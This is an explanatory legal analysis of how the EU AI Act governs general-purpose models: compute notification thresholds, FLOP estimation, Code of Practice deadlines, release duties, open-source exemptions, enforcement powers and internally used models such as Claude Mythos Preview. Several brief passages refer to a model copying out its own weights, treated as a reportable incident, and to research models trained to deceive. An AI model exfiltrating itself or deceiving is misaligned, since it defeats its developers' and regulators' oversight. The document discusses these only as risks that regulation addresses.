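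The distillation exclusion lets a company leave out the compute used to train a parent model when it counts the compute for a smaller model that learned from it. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller model distilled from it using less than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption would not apply to the smaller model, although it might have inherited much of the parent's ability. The company would still have to count the compute the parent used to generate private training data.

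### Two ways to estimate it

A provider may use any method that it believes to be accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, and the Commission describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N), the seconds they run (L), each chip's peak speed in operations per second (H) and the average share of that speed actually achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For large language models of a common type, this comes to roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. With P parameters and D tokens:

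C ≈ 6 × P × D

About two of the six operations come from running the token through the model, and about four from calculating how to adjust the parameters.

A planned model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four and a half times the threshold. The developer can use the hardware method to check whether the plan is realistic. The guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip and assume that training achieves half of it. At that rate, about 11,700 H100s would finish the run in 90 days.

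At a steady pace, the run uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and crosses 10^25 on about day 20. If the two-week notice period started at the crossing, the company would have until about day 34. But the company knew the size of the run when it fixed the plan. If it did so 30 days before the start, notice is due no later than 16 days before training begins, about seven weeks earlier. Even if the company first estimated the run's compute on the morning of day 1, it would have to notify by about day 15, before the run crossed the threshold.

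The formula depends on some assumptions:

- The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of them. If this one used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.
- D is the number of tokens the model processes, so a developer that goes through the same data three times has to count it three times.
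- The stretches of text that the model trains on are not too long, because relating each token to all the earlier ones takes additional work that the formula ignores. The guidelines say this work is negligible if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the tokens in the input. That looks like a slip. The paper they cite for the formula, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), makes the comparison with the model's width, a far smaller number, so the formula can undercount for training on very long documents.
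- The figure covers only the run itself. Private synthetic data and post-training come on top.

A 30% error either way would still leave the dense model in the example above the threshold, at between about 3.2 and 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The error matters more near the threshold, where a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may end up using 1.1 × 10^25. This is presumably why the Commission wants the provider to keep measuring.

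### One model from the start of pre-training

The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so compute used over many months counts toward one total. Otherwise, a developer could argue that each snapshot, fine-tuned variant or compressed version was a new model with its own small total. The model's lifecycle begins when the large run starts, though smaller experimental runs may come before it, and continues through post-training, release and later updates. On this view, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff used in February 2026 and the version that went to partners in April were the same model.

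The lifecycle also determines how long the main duties for systemic-risk models last. The guidelines expect providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. A provider that has given notice therefore can't leave risk assessment until just before release. The Act's operative articles do not define the lifecycle, so the duty to start this early depends on the Commission's interpretation and on recitals that refer to the "entire" lifecycle.

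### What the notice contains and what it does not do

The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. In practice, the Commission asks for the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Providers send the notice through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider that accepts the classification does not have to describe the model's expected abilities or how it plans to test them.

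Article 52 requires a company to notify the regulator but not to get permission to train. It sets no waiting period and does not require a reply before training starts, so the company in the example could send its notice and start the run the same afternoon.

According to Recital 112, early notice lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, learn which ones are coming and start talking to their developers. The recital adds that early notice is especially useful for open-weight models, whose providers may find it harder to comply after release. The Commission encourages close informal cooperation during training for the same reason.

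The AI Office has powers it can use after it receives a notice. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists requests for information, access to a model for evaluation, demands for risk mitigation, fines, and requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The list does not include an order to stop a training run, although a demand for mitigation could presumably affect how a company continues one.

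### Contesting the classification

When it submits its notice, a provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk despite being above the threshold. The burden of proof is on the provider. It should give the model's benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, a forecast based on how smaller models performed. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the expected use of tools.

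The European Commission says a provider can't escape classification by pointing to safeguards it has built or plans to build, since the model still poses risks that somebody has to manage. The most promising argument against classification is that the model will be well behind the leading ones. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models of the day, so the standard rises over time even if the compute threshold doesn't change. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A company planning a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 might have a decent case, but one planning 10^26 FLOP probably would not.

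This resembles the "positive safety determination" in the first draft of SB 1047, but failing has milder consequences in the EU. Training can go ahead while the Commission considers the arguments, though the provider's duties continue too. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission sends a draft decision and hears the provider's response. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition. According to the European Commission, an acceptance frees the provider from those duties only once it learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

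### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also classify a model itself when the provider has failed to notify. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined for the missing notice.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or access to tools can be decisive. Some of these criteria could apply during development, but the number of users could not, so designation is likely to come later than notification. The duties begin only when the provider learns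 of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but must give new reasons.

The panel provided few, if any, alerts in the first year. The European Commission's summer 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes a panel of 60 independent experts that had only recently held its first meeting.

### What the Code of Practice asks for before release

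Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, manage their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure, but it gives few details and no timetable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds more detail and a timetable. Signing is voluntary, and most providers of the most advanced models have signed. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

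A signatory first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how the company will assess its models' risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The company must have the Framework in place within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. The company writes one Framework for all its models and keeps it up to date, so these deadlines matter most for a company's first model above the threshold.

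The Framework must define the levels of risk the company will accept and the safeguards it will use at each level. It must also set out who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides these responsibilities into overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

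During development, the signatory runs quick evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or a new group of users. It must protect the weights against the attackers it expects. If somebody steals the weights, or the model copies itself out, the signatory has five days to send the AI Office a first report, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047.

Before releasing the model, the company does a full assessment in which it identifies the model's systemic risks, tests for them, and decides whether they are acceptable. Independent outside evaluators usually test the model alongside the company's own. The company has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation in every case. It puts the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office should have by the time the model goes on the market.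 A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

The table applies these dates to the example, assuming that the company signs the Code, has no Framework yet and gives notice on the last permitted day.

| Time | Event or duty |
|---|---|
| 30 days before training | Company fixes the plan and knows the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| 16 days before training | Notice to the Commission due |
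| Day 1 | Pre-training and the model's lifecycle begin |
| About day 12 | Framework due, with a copy to the AI Office within five business days |
| About day 20 | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP |
| Day 90 | Pre-training ends |
| Before release | Full risk assessment |
| At release | Model Report due, or an interim version |

The Framework is due eight days before the model crosses the threshold. The Code also goes further than Article 52, because a signatory promises to continue developing, using or selling a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. The company makes that judgment by its own criteria, but if it finds the risks unacceptable during a training run, it has committed to fixing the problem before continuing.

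A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice still has to comply with Article 55. The European Commission expects the company to report how it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

### How many models, and how many notices

The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission expected companies that were then training a systemic-risk model for the market, or planning to train one, to notify it by August 16. Providers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply.

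Estimates of how many models are above the threshold are rough because many developers do not publish their training compute. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) repeats the research group Epoch AI's figure of more than 30 in May 2026 and says the number had more than doubled, though the site rates the evidence as weak. A month earlier, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that people expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, so the count is probably well above 30 by now.

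The number of notices is harder to establish. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. But in its account of the rules' first year, the Commission says only that the AI Office received information and held technical discussions with providers, not how many had notified it or about which models. The AI Office evidently has some idea of which providers have systemic-risk models. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

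The growing count has led experts and EU governments to ask for a higher threshold, since 10^25 FLOP reflects the technology of 2023. The Commission can change the figure through secondary legislation called a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from the start of the year that prioritized a review of the threshold and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. By April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to an update. In May, the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the original version. The Omnibus of July 2026 did not change Article 52.

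Raising the threshold would help companies well behind the frontier mainly by sparing them the risk assessments, security measures and incident reports that come with the classification. The notice itself takes only one calculation and a page of explanation.

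## What EU law requires when a model is placed on the market

After a company has sent its notice about training compute, its next fixed deadline under the EU AI Act is the model's release, which the Act calls "placing on the market". By then the company needs its documentation, its copyright policy and, if it is based outside the EU, a representative in the Union. The provider of a systemic-risk model also has to manage the model's risks and, if it has signed the Code of Practice, must give the AI Office a report on them.

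### What counts as placing on the market

Article 3(9) of the AI Act defines placing on the market as the first making available of a model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. These definitions apply wherever the company is based. Both appear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act as amended in July 2026.

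The European Commission gives examples in its guidelines. A company places a model on the market when, for the first time in the Union, it:

- offers the model through a programming interface or a cloud computing service;
- uploads it to a public repository for download, or distributes it in a software library;
- builds it into a chatbot on a website or into a mobile app;
- copies it onto a customer's own infrastructure, or hands over a physical copy.

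The Commission also lists one kind of internal use, which matters mostly for models that never leave the company.

A company places a model on the market only once, because the definition covers only the first supply. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so an improved version released six months later is a further supply of a model already on the market. The provider has to update its documents but does not have to start the compliance process again.

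A developer can also take on these duties through another company's product. Suppose an American laboratory supplies its model only to an American software company, which builds an assistant and sells it in France. In the Commission's view, the model reaches the Union market when the assistant does, and the laboratory is the model's provider. The laboratory can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". The software company then becomes the provider and must document training it did not carry out. It would presumably have to get the information from the laboratory or keep its assistant out of the Union.

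### Access for a few selected firms

The definitions set no minimum number of customers. The guidelines treat a model as on the market once its developer makes it available to "a downstream actor" (singular) in the Union, and their examples include a copy on one customer's servers. Giving a few selected European firms access is therefore very probably enough, even if the developer charges nothing and refuses everyone else. On this reading, a limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview counts if any partner gets access in the Union.

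A developer might reply that it hasn't placed the model on the market because it only gave its partners a prototype to test. This argument has some basis because the Commission wants its examples read together with the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer that hands over a pre-production unit for testing has not yet placed it on the market. This exception would fit an outside evaluator who tests an unfinished model and reports back. It fits much less well if a bank uses the model to find security holes in its own software, since the bank is then using the model for its business. The Commission says each case needs its own assessment.

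### What every provider owes

Article 53 contains four main duties. It gives no deadline for them, but a company becomes a provider when it places a model on the market, so it needs to have everything ready by then.

The provider must draw up technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. Under the Act, it must keep this documentation on file and provide it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. In the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories agree to fulfil requests that the AI Office makes on a national authority's behalf, when the authority strictly needs the material for its supervisory work.

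The provider must also tell the firms that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, partly so that those firms can meet their own duties under the Act. A firm that thinks the provider has broken the rules can complain to the AI Office.

EU law lets authors and publishers opt out of having their works mined for data, and a provider must have a copyright policy for identifying and respecting those opt-outs. The Commission expects the provider to apply this policy throughout the model's lifecycle, including pre-training. A company becomes a provider when it releases the model, but a policy written then is too late if the company has already trained the model on books whose publishers had opted out. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the Commission does not require retraining where it is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, as long as the provider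 discloses and justifies this.

Finally, the provider must publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. This is the only one of the four items that the Act requires the provider to make public.

Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU, which include the leading American and Chinese laboratories, to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. This creates a mild conflict of interest, because the representative presumably wants to keep the provider as a client.

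The last column of the table covers models that qualify for the open-source exemption.

| Duty | Due | Who receives the result | Open-source model without systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | By release | Authorities, on request | Exempt |
| Information for downstream firms | By release | Firms building on the model | Exempt |
| Copyright policy | By release, but it governs training too | No duty to publish | Still owed |
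| Training-data summary | By release | The public | Still owed |
| Authorised representative | Before release | AI Office, on request | Exempt |

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, under the same one-third test that applies to notification. Its documentation then has to cover only the modification and the data used for it. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the company must meet the obligations in Article 55.

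### Systemic-risk models and the Model Report

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to do four more things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

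Much of the work Article 55 requires should begin long before release, because the article covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. For a company that has signed the Code of Practice, release mainly determines when the AI Office sees the results of that work.

The company reports to the AI Office in a Model Report, which Article 55 does not mention. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office must have the report before the model goes on the market. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a slightly looser deadline, under which a report sent on release day is on time. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold.

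Neither the Act nor the Code requires the company to wait for the AI Office to read the Model Report before releasing the model. If the company sends only an interim version at first, the public may use the model for three weeks before the full report arrives. The report helps the AI Office supervise a model already on the market, but it is a poor tool for stopping a release.

The company must also update the report when something materially undermines its reasoning about the risks, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

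The Commission interprets "serious incident" broadly to include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights law, if the model directly or indirectly led to them. The term also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights. The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". According to BCLP, these are two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

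### The open-source exemption

Some providers that publish their weights need not write technical documentation, give information to downstream firms or appoint a representative. The Act exempts them on the grounds that anyone can examine an open model, so the public already gets much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to provide. Published weights reveal little about the training data, however, so these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained on.

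To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and release it under a license that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission rejects licenses that allow only research or non-commercial use, prohibit redistribution, or require a separate license above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama 3 license did at 700 million monthly users. The license may restrict dangerous applications if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

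The provider also must not make money from access to the model. Charging commercial users would disqualify the provider, even if academics use the model for free, and so would offering the model only on the provider's own website with paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data generally counts as making money from access, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security. The provider may still sell optional support or a premium version.

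The open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. A company that trains a model with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it under a fully open license must meet all the obligations in Articles 53 to 55, just like a company that keeps its weights private. This seems right, since no one can tell from the weights whether or how the developer tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

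An open model that is below the threshold at release loses the exemption if the Commission later designates it as a systemic-risk model. This could be harsh on the provider, which would then need documentation, possibly a representative, and a way to manage the risks of a model already running on other people's computers.

### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure that aims to have a system returned, take it out of service or disable it. These definitions presumably apply to models too.

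A provider can recall a model that runs on its own servers by closing the interface to European customers, which takes the model off the Union market within minutes. A customer with a copy on its own infrastructure has to delete it, and the provider can probably insist on this if the contract requires it.

Recall is harder once people have downloaded the weights. The provider can delete its repository page, ask other sites to remove their copies and stop publishing updates. This makes the model harder to find and would probably lead most large companies to drop it, since few want to sell a product built on a recalled model. But the provider cannot disable a file on a stranger's computer, and an open license has usually given that person permission to pass it on. Article 93 is directed at providers, so it does not give the Commission power over everyone who downloaded the model. The Act defines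 recall by its aim, so a provider that does all it can might comply fully even while thousands of copies stay in use.

The Commission's strongest power over an open-weight model is therefore least effective when the Commission would most need it. Nearly all the protection has to come from the assessment before publication, when the AI Office may not yet have the Model Report.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

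Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had three main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which the AI Office exercises.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can request access through an interface or other technical means, including to source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 neither states this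 nor limits evaluations to released models. However, it requires "providers" to give access, and a company with nothing on the market could dispute that it is a provider.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to mitigate risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Restriction, withdrawal or recall must be necessary and appropriate, but the article does not explicitly require an evaluation first. The article also does not mention steps to comply with Article 55, though the Commission can fine a provider for breaching it. The AI Office may talk to the provider before the Commission makes a request. If the provider offers commitments to mitigate risk, the Commission can make them binding.

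Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with €20 billion in turnover risks up to €600 million, while one with hardly any sales still risks up to €15 million. The Act caps many other fines on small companies at the lower figure, but not these. By comparison, SB 1047 would have capped the first fine for a model just above its cost threshold at about $10 million.

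The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, withholding information or giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a requested measure, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Commitments made under the Code can count in the provider's favor.

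The AI Office used Article 91 first, in letters dated August 24, 2026 and titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler considers the title misleading given what the AI Office requested. He infers that it expects providers to have worked out by now whether their models are covered, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Before August, he had found its approach very cooperative. The title is also legally misleading, because under Article 91 providers "shall supply" the information, and ignoring a request is an offense under Article 101. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream firms, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

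On December 2, more than three months later, Mätzler was still using these first requests to work out what the AI Office expects. A fine by then would have been surprisingly quick, given the steps that have to come first.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus of July 2026 left all these duties and powers unchanged. In the chapter on general-purpose models, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended only Article 56, on codes of practice. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act and give it general validity across the Union, which was one way of extending the Code to companies that refuse to sign. The legislators reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because a code has limited legal effect and following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

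The Omnibus also gave the AI Office much stronger powers over AI systems, including many of those built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. It can enter business premises in the Union, copy and seal records, question staff and impose daily penalties. Articles 91 to 93 give it no comparable powers over models. If a laboratory with a Dublin office sells a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office may be able to search that office to investigate the chatbot, but to investigate the model itself it has to request documents and access.

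## How EU law treats a model that is never released

It is unclear what obligations the AI Act places on a company that trains a model far above 10^25 FLOP, lets its staff use it for years and never offers it to a customer. The Act does not clearly state that it covers models used only inside the company that built them, and no court has ruled on the question. The situation is not rare. Pistillo cites an estimate from the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

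### Provisions that point in different directions

Several parts of the Act suggest that a developer owes nothing until release:

- Under Article 3(3), the developer of a general-purpose model is a provider only if it places the model on the market.
- Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market.
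- Article 2(8) exempts all research, testing and development on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.
- Recital 97 explains that providers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market.

Read literally, these provisions mean that a model in training is not yet a general-purpose model, its developer is not yet a provider, and the Act does not cover its training. But Article 52 can require notice before pre-training starts, and Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development. These articles would make little sense if nobody could be a provider before release.

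The easiest way to reconcile them is to treat a company as a provider from the start if it intends to put the model on the market. That works for an ordinary commercial model, but it doesn't settle how to treat a company that has no such intention.

### Whether a developer with no plan to release must notify

The argument against a duty to notify rests on the Act's definitions. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, concludes from them that the duties on general-purpose models apply only to models that reach the market. It calls this a structural gap in the Act and predicts that lawmakers will eventually fill it with some category of "quasi-provider". The European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines use language that fits this reading, telling providers to notify the AI Office about systemic-risk models "to be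 placed on the EU market".

The argument for a duty starts from Article 52, which is triggered by a model's capabilities or compute, not its release. The same page from the Commission also says that providers must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk", without mentioning the market. A model kept in-house is just as powerful, so the AI Office has the same reason to want early notice. Recital 97 adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", although "relevant" leaves room to argue about which obligations apply.

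The argument against a duty to notify seems stronger for a company that will only train, test and store its model, because Article 52 addresses providers and this company will never become one. But the Commission counts some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market. On that view, a company that intends its staff to use its model in one of those ways would have to notify, even if it never offers the model to customers.

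A company may also sincerely plan to keep a model for itself and later decide to sell it. The two weeks for giving notice would then presumably begin with that decision, when the model may already have been finished for months. The AI Office would have lost its early warning, and it has no easy way to check what the company originally intended. Since a notice takes so little effort to write, a cautious company would probably send one anyway.

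### How internal use could put a model on the market

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the working product built around one or more models, including the interface and any tools. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo's chapter of May 2026 examines several ways the Act could still apply to a model that a company uses only internally, although a quick reading of the article suggests that such use triggers no obligations.

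His main argument begins with Article 3(11), which defines putting an AI system into service as supplying it for first use by a deployer or "for own use in the Union". The Act doesn't define "supply", but other EU product laws use the word to explain what making a product available means. The definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether its users are employees or customers. So if an American laboratory gives the staff of its Dublin office an internal coding assistant, it has arguably put a system into service in the Union.

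Under recital 97, when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Employees rarely work with bare weights, because a model needs at least an interface to write software or run experiments, and usually also access to code, files and computing power. Pistillo infers that most useful internal deployment involves a system, and so also places the model on the market. The laboratory would then be the model's provider, with all the duties in Articles 53 to 55 if the model is a systemic-risk model.

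The part about systems is the strongest, because the words "own use" are in the binding text. The part about models depends on a recital, which can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo cites a Court of Justice judgment that allows this use of recitals. But when he discusses another recital, which seems to exempt more research than the articles do, he objects that a recital may not depart from the provisions it accompanies. A laboratory could raise the same objection against him. Article 3(9) requires a first supply on the Union market, and a company that gives a tool to its own staff may not be supplying any market.

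Two further arguments depend on where people use the system or its results. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the Union, and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. This could include a laboratory's European staff. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use their system's output in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a laboratory that runs an AI system abroad to automate its research and shares the results with colleagues in Europe, who use them.

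Internal use fits the wording of both provisions fairly well, but they concern AI systems, while the duties described in the previous sections fall on providers of general-purpose models. A company covered only because it deploys a system, or because somebody in Europe uses the output, does not have to document the underlying model or assess its systemic risks. Those duties apply only if the company has placed the model on the market.

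Finally, Pistillo argues that internal use is itself a form of placing on the market. Placement requires a commercial activity, which the Blue Guide describes as providing goods in a business-related context. An EU regulation on products linked to deforestation explicitly includes use in a trader's own business in its definition of commercial activity. Together, these definitions could cover a company that makes a model available to its own staff for business purposes.

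Pistillo himself has doubts about this argument because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves hardly any difference between that term and "putting into service". The legislators also worded the two definitions differently, writing "on the Union market" in one and "in the Union" in the other. His doubts seem justified, since a definition written for goods such as coffee and timber is weak support for the claim that a company's own office is a market.

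He also points out that if the Act leaves out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would, oddly, cover a company's internal tools if they used a narrow model but not if they used the company's most capable one. This is a fair point about the Act's purpose, though he acknowledges in a footnote that the result might be consistent with the Act, which generally puts lighter duties on models than on systems.

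Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of this analysis, concluded that deploying a "model or system" internally triggers the Act. The 2026 chapter is more cautious, drawing that conclusion only for systems and treating models as covered when they are integrated into one. Both versions describe the overall question as open.

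### The exemptions for research

A laboratory would probably first cite Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before the model or system goes on the market or into service. If internal use counts as putting a system into service, the exemption ends when that use begins.

Pistillo finds it unclear whether, even before that point, Article 2(8) covers all planning, pre-training and post-training or only some of these. The overlap between development and use makes this harder to settle. Staff may start working with an early version while training continues, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, and the company can describe the same activity as a test or as everyday work. SB 1047 dealt with this by exempting only use "exclusively" for training or evaluation. Article 2(8) has no such word, although recital 97 refers to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development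 and prototyping.

Article 2(6), by contrast, can continue to apply after use begins. It exempts AI systems and models, including their output, if a company developed them specifically for scientific research and development and put them into service only for that. The exemption is narrow because the company must have built the model or system for that purpose and must use it for nothing else. A general-purpose model that helps with experiments and also writes product code does not qualify.

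The hardest case is a model that does AI research, since its discoveries may end up in the company's next product. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research and exempts it only until the resulting model or system is put into service or on the market. The Act defines neither kind, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Research is product-oriented if it relates to developing a product or improving how it is made, for example in a pilot plant.

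By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would count as science. So might a model built to find out how neural networks compute their answers. A system that searches for ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. Some pure science projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data-protection law describes scientific research without limiting its scale. A general discovery about how models learn can also be both good science and immediately useful in the next commercial model.

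Because Article 2(6) refers to AI systems "or" AI models, a laboratory could also build a research system around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system, even though it did not develop the model for science. Pistillo leaves open whether this claim would succeed. If it did, the exemption could cover a large part of automated AI research, provided that the research counts as scientific. The exclusion of product-oriented research would then be the main limit on the exemption.

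### Purely internal processes

Right after the sentence on integration, recital 97 makes an exception for a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes. The obligations should not apply if these processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect the rights of natural persons. The exception weakens Pistillo's main argument, because many internal tools would meet both conditions.

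The Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally in a process that is essential to a product or service it offers others, or in one that affects people's rights in the Union. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, interprets the recital and the guidelines in much the same way. It answers "Generally, no" to whether the Act applies to a model used only internally, but treats the company as a provider if either kind of use occurs.

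This view is narrower than Pistillo's, which would cover most internal use through integration, and broader than a strict reading of Article 3(9), which would require supply to someone else. The Commission has not explained how essential a process must be. A model that summarizes meetings is easy to exclude, but one that writes most of the code for a chatbot that Europeans pay for looks essential. Few processes would count as essential if a company could exclude any that its engineers could do more slowly. The status of a model that helps train its successor is less clear, since the product that depends on it may not exist yet.

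For frontier models, the sentence right after the exception in recital 97 may matter more than any of this. Under that sentence, systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The natural reading is that a company can't use the exception for a model above 10^25 FLOP, even if staff only use it to summarize meetings. An opponent could argue that no obligation is "relevant" until the model is on the market. The Commission's summary of its position does not distinguish systemic-risk models from others on this point. A company that relied on the exception for a frontier model would be taking a risk.

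The table shows whether the model would count as placed on the market in six situations. It does not account for the sentence on systemic-risk models, which could change the Commission's "Probably not" to "yes".

| Situation | If only supply to others counts | Commission's guidelines | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, tested and stored | No | No | No |
| Built and used only for scientific research | No | No | No |
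| Summarizes meetings for staff in the EU | No | Probably not | Arguably yes |
| Does work essential to a product sold in the EU | No | Yes | Yes, if put into service in the EU |
| Screens job applicants in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goes to one partner company in the EU | Yes | Very probably | Yes |

The Court of Justice could read the law more narrowly or more broadly than the Commission does, but until it rules, the Commission's view matters most in practice. The best argument for covering internal use combines recital 97's sentence on integration with the Commission's own examples. It doesn't require an unusual meaning of "market", and it explains why an internal coding tool might be covered while a stored model is not.

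### Claude Mythos Preview

During Claude Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use, its status under the guidelines depended on how Anthropic's staff used it. If they used it for work essential to products that Anthropic sold in Europe, it was already on the market. On Pistillo's reading, giving staff in a European office a tool built on the model would have been enough for the model to count as on the market.

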